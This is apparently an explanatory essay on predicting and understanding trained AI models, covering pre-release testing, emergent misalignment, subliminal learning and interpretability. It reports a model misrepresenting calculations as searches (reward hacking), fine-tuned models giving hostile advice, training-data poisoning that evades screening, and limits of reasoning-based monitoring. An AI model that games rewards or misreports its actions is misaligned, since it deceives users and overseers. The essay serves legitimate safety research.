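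Developers also turn known faults into permanent tests, as programmers do with bugs. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the developers did not intend. *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI's safety report on a later model, includes a test for it.

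Tests for known habits can't detect new ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a broader method. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, from users who allow this, removes the last answer from each, and has the new model write its own. Automatic graders count known kinds of misbehavior in the new answers, and another program looks for unfamiliar kinds. After the release, OpenAI repeats the count on real conversations to check how well the first count predicted the model's behavior.

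Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They looked at kinds of misbehavior that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. In the 13 cases where they could compare the method with OpenAI's older tests, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 and the older tests in 7. The method's typical forecast of how often a behavior would occur was off by a factor of 1.5. In a retrospective check, it would also have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out.

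For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were on average only about as accurate as assuming that every kind of misbehavior would stay as common as before. The largest miss was for calculator hacking, which Williams and colleagues expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers and later found in 35.2. They blame this mainly on differences between the test environment and the live service, most of which they suspect arose because they generated the test answers with a different software pipeline. They have since addressed that problem. The method also can't measure behavior that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages.

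If OpenAI had replayed real conversations in April 2025, it would have seen plenty of flattering answers, but somebody would still have had to count them as a fault. In the A/B test, which also used real conversations, users' pleasure at being flattered counted in the update's favor.

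## A model trained on insecure code that changed its behavior elsewhere

Programmers often review source code before it runs, because a careful reader can usually tell roughly what a program will do. If training is a kind of compiling, developers should be able to review a dataset the same way. Review was unlikely to catch the goblins, because the examples included a huge number of the model's own answers and nobody was looking for creatures. A small dataset on one subject, with a fault any security expert could point out, should be much easier to review.

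### Six thousand coding answers

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the result of fine-tuning language models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The team first reported this result in February 2025. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file. The function in the answer copies it, then lets everyone with access to the computer read, change or run the copy, which the user had not asked for. None of the answers in the dataset came with a comment or warning.

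After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80% of coding requests that were not in its training data, as the training examples would lead one to expect. Betley and colleagues then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Its answers were harmful or hostile 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o's never were. One answer advised a user who was tired of their husband to consider hiring a hitman, and another said that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, since a model is misaligned when it acts against what people want from it.

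According to the paper's supplement, an unmodified GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and anything below 30 counted as misaligned. The researchers left out answers too confused to judge.

The same 6,000 examples affected other models very differently. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct less than 10% of the time. GPT-3.5 showed very little of the effect and GPT-4o-mini almost none. When asked to answer in Python code, every model trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers more often, including some that had seemed unaffected when asked ordinary questions.

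### The same code with a reason

To find out what in the dataset caused this, Betley and colleagues changed one thing at a time. Models trained to answer the same kind of requests with secure code did not become misaligned. Training a model to comply with harmful requests did not have the same effect either. Such a model helps a user who asks for something dangerous, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused these requests but gave malicious answers to innocent questions.

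In the most informative control, the insecure code stayed the same, but the user asked for code with a security flaw, for instance to show to a computer security class. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. A reviewer who checked only the answers would find the same flaws in both datasets and couldn't tell which one would produce a hostile model.

The leading explanation is that the original examples fit two programs. One writes insecure code and otherwise behaves as before. The other acts as a generally malicious assistant, which writes insecure code to harm the user. This is another case of underspecification, and training mostly produced the second program.

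Owain Evans, who supervised the research, explains this change in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. A language model first learns to imitate all kinds of people from internet text, and later training adds the helpful assistant as one more character. The internet has plenty of people who are malicious in general, but very few who secretly sabotage Python code while being kind and honest about everything else.

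Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose that in the starting model, a helpful assistant is 1,000 times as likely as a malicious one, which is 100 times as likely as one that is malicious only about code. The helpful assistant writes flawed code by mistake 1% of the time, and the other two write it on purpose 80% of the time. Each training example multiplies a character's likelihood by its chance of writing the answer in that example. If the user asks for the flaw, all three characters write it 80% of the time.

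| Character of the assistant | Before training | After three unrequested flaws | After three requested flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 99.9% | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| Malicious in general | 0.1% | 98.8% | 0.1% |
| Malicious only about code | 0.001% | 1.0% | 0.001% |

More examples would not make the narrow character any more likely relative to the other malicious character, because both write flawed code equally often. The ratio between them stays at 100 to 1, as set by the starting model. The calculation may also explain why the weaker models changed less. Evans suggests that they may not understand what is wrong with the code. If a model can't tell flawed code from sound code, the examples give it no evidence of bad character.

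Gradient descent does not carry out this calculation, and the calculation only partly matches the experiment. The malicious character ends up almost certain in the table, but the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only a fifth of the time. Evans describes the result as a mixture in which the old helpful character still appears often.

In 2025, Tan et al. and Wichers et al. turned the idea of changing the context into a training method called inoculation prompting. During training, a prompt presents the bad behavior as requested or acceptable, so the model can learn it without changing character. The prompt is absent when people use the model. Evans says this helps a lot on ordinary test questions, as does mixing in good data or training on good data afterward. But the misalignment can return when a question resembles the original training examples.

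In one of his experiments, most of the dataset was normal recipes, but the recipes with fish or seafood contained a harmful ingredient. The trained model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

### Evidence from inside the models

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) looked for the malicious character in the network's internal values. They compared models before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that separates these values into distinct patterns, or features. Several of the features they found correspond to misaligned characters. One, the "toxic persona" feature, controlled emergent misalignment most strongly and could be used to predict whether a model would show it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples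 restored good behavior, though Evans's warning about contexts that resemble the original examples may apply here too.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) showed that models can learn the narrow program if the loss function includes a term that penalizes departures from the original model's behavior. The broad program had a lower loss and was less sensitive to disturbances. If that holds for the insecure code too, the broad program fits the examples better than the narrow one. The case would then partly resemble the Covid networks that learned to tell adults from children, where the wrong program also fit the data better.

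*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. Erosion can hardly be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had only learned to predict text and had no safety training. After fine-tuning, this model answered every question with code, so they put their questions inside the code of a small web application. The model trained on insecure code often gave misaligned answers, and the one trained on secure code did not. The researchers advise caution about the exact rates, because it can be hard to tell whether a line of malicious code is a misaligned answer or just more insecure code.

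None of the explanations is settled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that each rests on a different combination of datasets, models and training methods, so nobody can test them against one another. The paper also criticizes the usual measurements, because most studies use at most about fifty questions and the reported rate changes with the questions, the judge and the cutoff. A model that has only become less capable can also look misaligned.

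Domingues and colleagues built their own test, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no increase in bad behavior, so the effect is real. But two models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. GPT-4o's 20% is therefore a rough measure of how far the model changed, and is little help in predicting what it would do.

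### Liking owls, in numbers

Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences written by another copy of GPT-4o, which had been instructed to be "evil and misaligned". They removed that instruction from the training data. The trained model gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions were formatted like the training data. In this case a reviewer might have noticed something wrong with the data, because numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, appeared often.

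In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from numbers that contain no hint of it. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything besides numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often named the owl.

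The preference carried over when the teacher and student came from the same starting model, but not when one was a GPT model and the other was Meta's Llama. Evans concludes that the numbers probably have no hidden meaning connected with owls, because models trained on similar internet text should all have picked up such a meaning.

A toy model with one weight, a, shows how the starting model can matter. Suppose it outputs the number 2a and gives owls a score of 3a. At a = 1, the number is 2 and the score is 3. Raising a to 1.1 produces a teacher with a higher owl score, 3.3, and also changes its number to 2.2. A student that starts as a copy of the original model and trains only on the number 2.2 can match it only by raising a to 1.1, which raises its owl score to 3.3 too.

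Suppose another model computes its number as 2a but its owl score as 3b, where b is a separate weight that is also 1. Before training, it behaves exactly like the first model. Training on the same data also raises its a to 1.1, but its owl score stays at 3. Nobody could predict this difference from the data, or even from the two models' behavior before training.

Large networks share most of their weights between tasks, so they are closer to the first case. Cloud and colleagues also analyzed the general case mathematically. In simplified form, let Δ be the list of small weight changes that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let g be the list of slopes that measure how strongly each weight affects one number in the output. The teacher's number differs from the starting model's by about g·Δ, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A gradient descent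 step toward the teacher's number changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of (g·Δ)g. The overlap between that change and the teacher's is

Δ · (g·Δ)g = (g·Δ)²

This overlap is never negative, so no such step moves the student away from the teacher. A student with different starting weights has different slopes, so the overlap can be negative.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much of the starting model has to match. They used versions of a small language model, Pythia-160M, that differed in their initial random weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. The table gives the share of students that were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student trained on ordinary numbers, and the typical increase among those students.

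| Student compared with teacher | Students above every control | Median increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect therefore doesn't require the teacher and student to share a starting model, but it was much smaller when they didn't. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which contain far more information than the numbers the teacher writes. In that experiment, sharing a starting model gave no consistent advantage.

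The numbers also sometimes contain clues. When the researchers replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn with the same frequencies, students from three Pythia models still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, while students from OLMo, another family of models, acquired 5% to 36%. A statistician who compared the lists with those of an ordinary model might have noticed unusual frequencies in the Pythia lists, but would have had no reason to connect them with owls or cats.

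### When the effect disappears

Subliminal learning is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in open models for more animals than Cloud and colleagues had, but not for dolphins, and not at all in Llama 3.1. They connected it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits how many independent directions the change can take. In their tests, the animal preference was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

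The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. In one case, the student was trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. With the same prompt, 97.9% of its answers to a question about animals mentioned wolves, compared with 0.9% when the prompt called it Qwen.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected part of this result. Lower ranks need larger steps in gradient descent, and with the step size tuned for each rank, the preference was strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily as the rank rose. After training on the same 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. A penalty on large weight changes also strengthened the effect, so LoRA is not essential. More unique examples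 strengthened it too.

These results add the starting model and the training method to Karpathy's source code. The starting model matters because it brings its entire pretraining with it. *Follow the Gradient* (Vetter et al., 2026) traced the character features behind emergent misalignment to documents in the pretraining data. The training method matters because the same examples and starting model gave 3% or 87% depending on how many directions the weights could move in.

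There is also no simple rule for choosing the method. Soligo and colleagues used a penalty for departing from the original model to keep bad behavior narrow, but Feng and colleagues found that penalties helped a hidden preference spread.

### Reviewing a dataset

Before publishing, Evans's group asked some people to predict the result of the insecure-code experiment without telling them it was surprising, and they did not expect it. The survey was small, but Evans also knows of no earlier theory that predicted the effect.

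In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested prediction more systematically, using language models as the reviewers. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. Each reviewer saw a description of the model and part of the dataset, then estimated the chance that training would clearly increase a given failure. The score is how often a reviewer gave a higher estimate to a case where the increase occurred than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models predicting the effects of their own training scored 0.45.

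A system designed for the task reached 0.80. It uses a language model to examine the dataset and rate how strongly and how broadly the examples push toward misbehavior. A formula then combines these ratings with how often the failure appeared in earlier training runs and how prone the model already was to it. Reading the data therefore helps, but the system also relies on records of what happened when other models trained on other data, whereas someone reviewing a C program doesn't need statistics on how similar programs turned out.

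The effects of training on harmless data are even harder to judge. Evans's group trained a model on about 200 bird names that had gone out of use since the 19th century. The model began to answer as if it were living in that century, and named the electric telegraph as a recent invention. The researchers discovered this by accident, and some models trained on the names don't change this way. In another experiment, training a model on 90 innocuous facts about tastes and biography, none of which mentioned Hitler, led it to identify as him and express his political views.

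Checking examples one at a time would miss this kind of problem. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that adding clean examples to poisoned data can strengthen the poison's effect.

The evidence supports the reply that most fine-tuning generalizes as intended. The models trained on secure code behaved normally, as did nearly all the controls that Domingues and colleagues trained on good answers. In the forecasting test, the failure in question appeared in only about 22% of cases, although the researchers had built many of the datasets to cause failures. Broad generalization also makes fine-tuning worthwhile. A company that trains a chatbot on a few thousand polite, accurate answers wants it to be polite and accurate about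 everything else too.

But the exceptions can also occur outside contrived experiments. Evans describes models that Anthropic trained to help with any request so that its staff could measure dangerous abilities. The models turned out to be somewhat misaligned in their own behavior, which nobody had intended.

If exceptions are rare, even a fairly good forecaster raises too many false alarms. Chen and colleagues' system was right about 70% of the time on a test set where half the cases were failures. Suppose it is equally reliable on good and bad datasets, and ten datasets in a thousand would cause a failure. It would catch seven of them, but it would also flag 297 of the 990 good ones, so only about 2% of its warnings would be correct. Chen and colleagues say the forecasts are not yet reliable enough to guide the choice of training data in practice.

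For now, the most direct way to predict what a dataset will do is to train a trial copy of the model on it and test that copy on many unrelated subjects, alongside a control trained on similar but harmless examples. The trial has to use the same starting model and training method as the final run. Otherwise a developer might run the trial by training all the weights, see the model name cats 3% of the time, and approve the dataset, even though training a rank-1 addition on it would produce 87%. The test questions also have to cover the subject where the behavior changed. With the fish recipes, somebody would have had to think of asking about the sea.

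## A small network whose learned method was worked out

Developers need trial copies because they can't tell what a model will do by reading its weights. But researchers have worked out the methods that a few very small networks learned. The best-known of these networks does a kind of addition that a programmer could write in one line, so we can compare the learned program with the hand-written one.

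In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network had one layer and, judging by the sizes listed in the paper, about 226,000 weights. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers. Each number was given as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 51 comes after 50.

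The network first memorized the training sums, getting all of them right but doing badly on the others. Its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. A memorized table and a general method fit the training sums equally well, but the general method needed smaller weights, so it was favored by weight decay, the setting that keeps weights small. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network never learned the general method.

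### Adding angles on a circle

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where

w = 2πk / 113

and k is a whole number that sets the frequency, or how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go around the circle. Since 113 lands on the same point as 0, the network needs no extra step for starting again at 0.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. It then combines the two numbers with identities from school trigonometry:

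cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Next, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. The network computes a score like this for a few different frequencies, adds up the scores and outputs the c with the highest total.

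The arithmetic is easier with 12 numbers, as on a real clock. Take 9 + 7, which should give 4. With k = 1, each step is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. The angle 270° has cosine 0 and sine −1, and 210° has cosine −0.87 and sine −0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 120°, the position of 4.

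The right answer scores 1, but its neighbors, 3 and 5, score 0.87, so a small error could change the result. A second frequency, k = 5, places each number 150° from the one before, so the neighbors are far from the right answer.

| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 or 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
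| 0 or 8 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 or 11 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With 113 numbers, any single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and two wrong answers a score of 0.998 each. The network used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

### Deleting and replacing parts

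A formula can match a network's output even if the network computes that output in a different way. Nanda and colleagues therefore changed parts of the network to check whether the effects matched what their explanation predicted.

They first fitted a weighted sum of the five cosines to the network's scores, and it accounted for 95% of the variation. They then took 433 of the 512 units in the main layer and replaced each unit's output with a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3%, and accuracy did not change.

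Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, but deleting everything else lowered it by 70%, so the rest had apparently been adding noise. In another test, removing just ten directions from the main layer's output, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, made the network do worse than random guessing.

A programmer gets the same answers in Python with (a + b) % 113. Nanda and colleagues wrote that their analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort", even though they had chosen a task with a known mathematical structure. They found what went into and came out of the main layer, but not how its ReLU units turned one into the other.

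Nearly two years later, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) filled this gap for a closely related network. Each unit computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate an integral proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). Yip and colleagues could then calculate a limit on the layer's error without running it on every input. In February 2026, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* described how such frequencies arise in two-layer networks. The frequencies compete within each unit during training, and the random starting weights determine which one dominates.

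### The Clock and the Pizza

Another network trained on the same task may use a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and varied how much the networks could use attention, the component that determines how much each part of the input counts. Networks with ordinary attention seemed to add angles as Nanda and colleagues had described, a method the paper calls the Clock. Networks whose attention was fixed to count both numbers equally used another method, called the Pizza.

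In the Pizza method, the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average usually lies inside the circle, on a line through the center that depends only on the answer. The lines for the different answers divide the circle into slices. The score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor is close to zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then near the center, where all the slices meet. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the center, and so do 2 and 8, although the answers should be 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A Pizza network using only one circle got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the Clock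 network got all of them right.

The method a network learned depended on the strength of attention and the width of the network, though every run in the comparison had 100% held-out accuracy. Only about a third of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the details of those networks' methods for later work. These differences do no harm here, because the networks can't receive numbers outside the table. With the bracket networks, however, the held-out test missed differences that led to opposite answers on other strings.

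Researchers still disagree about what the Clock network does. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and found that the inputs to its main layer formed the same disc as in the Pizza network. In their view, both networks use the same method, and the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". But *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) used Zhong and colleagues' scale to measure networks trained with several learning rules. All of them scored at least 0.976, and only a score below 0.6 counts as a Pizza. Changing the learning rule did change how many frequencies the networks relied on.

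Nanda and colleagues' main claim, that these networks use sines and cosines at a few frequencies, still stands nearly four years after they published it. How the networks combine the two numbers is less certain, even though many researchers have studied this network and it is tiny by current standards.

### Reading larger models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to trace computations in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute network with 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept. For a given prompt, they mapped which features influenced which others. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer, Austin. To test this, they suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself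 and activated features for California, and Claude answered Sacramento.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the same model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the sum, while another works out the last digit exactly, which is addition modulo 10. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, so asking a model how it works is no substitute for examining its internal computation.

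Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in these cases, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A trained person usually needed one to two hours to understand the main steps for one prompt, not counting the tests. The substitute network also doesn't reproduce Claude exactly, and it leaves attention unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing wrong with a model using this method would be only weak evidence that the model was safe.

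In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to read. They trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. The researchers looked for the smallest part of each model that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

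Gao and colleagues chose three of these parts because they looked simple, and worked out each by hand in roughly a day. The one for quotation marks needs only nine connections. One unit detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark. But the units and channels involved have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even this explanation leaves out most of their connections.

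Gao and colleagues also predicted a fault from their explanation of how the model does another task. The model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, so the model would close a nested list as if it were a simple one. The model made this mistake, and long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. Reading the network had shown them which inputs would make it fail, just as Gulwani had found such inputs by reading his slash-counting program.

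But such a model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one of the same ability. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it infeasible to build a leading model this way or to explain an existing one fully. A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, which they can't do with ordinary models.

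Researchers disagree about how easily large models can be understood. Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued in a blog post that networks may be much easier to understand than researchers had thought. For example, one unit in an older image classifier responds to both cars and cats, which had looked like a sign of hopeless complexity, but Cammarata found that it detects a V shape common to both. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, also reports two skeptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. There is no agreed way to measure such a percentage, but two reviews from 2026 also describe a wide gap in understanding. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that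 most detailed explanations concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most current methods explain how a model produces a single token, and behavior that develops over a long answer remains hard to explain.

Two leading research teams have changed their goals. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious attempts to reconstruct what networks compute to working on problems they could help solve directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team used to focus on explaining models completely, but now prioritizes detecting misbehavior that a model doesn't mention in its answers and finding the causes of incidents. He attributes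 the change largely to urgent safety work, so it does not mean that full explanation has proved impossible.

### Grown or compiled

Some critics conclude that we should not call these models software. In *Technologies and Terminology*, David Manheim describes them as "inscrutable models grown on vast datasets" and suggests the name "deepware".

Manheim accepts that a model runs as software, just as a human body runs on chemistry, but he argues that classifying it as software misleads people about what to expect. Demski compares this classification to insisting that software is just hardware because every program exists as physical states in a machine. That is true, but someone who thought this way would not have foreseen that programming would become a separate profession with its own concepts. Manheim thinks deep learning is a change of the same size, and that "program", "code" and "algorithm"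 are becoming less useful terms.

His strongest argument is that every large software project has people who understand at least large sections of it, because otherwise nobody could develop it. People can build a deep learning model without that understanding. This is compatible with Warden's remark that nobody fully understands large systems, since different people can understand different sections.

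Nanda and colleagues used mathematics and experiments to understand the modular addition network, much as a scientist would study something found in nature, which supports Manheim. But they found an algorithm they could describe in a few lines, which contradicts him. One commenter on Manheim's essay replied that early electronics and badly organized software also seemed inscrutable, and warned against assuming that today's problems are permanent.

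Defenders of Karpathy's comparison can also point out that a compiled binary is unreadable at first sight. Compilers even replace a programmer's method with a stranger one. Division is slow, so a compiler will typically calculate (a + b) % 113 by multiplying by a constant instead. For sums up to 224, it could multiply the sum by 145, divide by 16,384 and round down, which a computer does by dropping 14 binary digits. The result is 1 if the sum is at least 113 and 0 if it is smaller, which shows whether to subtract 113. For a sum of 150, 21,750 / 16,384 is about 1.33, which rounds down to 1, so the answer is 150 - 113 = 37. Someone who found 145 in a binary might be as puzzled as someone who found sines in a network that adds whole numbers.

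But people worked out in advance how to choose such constants, and they can prove the result is right for every sum in the range. The programmer also understood the line of code that the compiler translated. Even if that line is lost, a specialist who studies the binary is recovering something somebody once knew.

The method first existed in the network's weights, and people discovered it there afterward. In Karpathy's scheme, the network's source code was a list of about 3,830 solved sums, an architecture and a loss function, none of which describes a circle.

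In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same general algorithm in different ways. They compare this to how two versions of a conventional program can compile to very different machine code. If they are right, an explanation of one network may help explain the next. But the researchers had to infer the shared algorithm from trained networks, whereas a programmer knows the algorithm before compiling.

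It also helped that modular addition has a short description. Much of what a language model does may not have one. Another commenter on Manheim's essay argued that any system, however logical its parts, becomes "an opaque mess" once it has learned the complexity of the real world. Gao and colleagues also think capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, a hand-written program of the same ability, if anyone could write one, might be just as hard to understand.

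### When checking is enough

If people can check a program's results, they may reasonably choose one they can't read, as Karpathy expected them to with his 99% accurate model. A computer can compare all 12,769 of the addition network's answers with the right ones almost instantly. If they all match, people can trust the answers without knowing about the circles. Similarly, ordinary code measures the error of the model in the learned database index on every stored key.

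Most networks have far too many possible inputs for this. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁵ sequences of ten words, so any test covers only a tiny sample. A partial explanation can help people decide what to test. Gao and colleagues tried long lists because they knew their model averaged over the text. A team that found such a fault could add long lists to both the tests and the training data.

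Developers can also partly check the largest models by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey warns that this check may be becoming less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out the steps.
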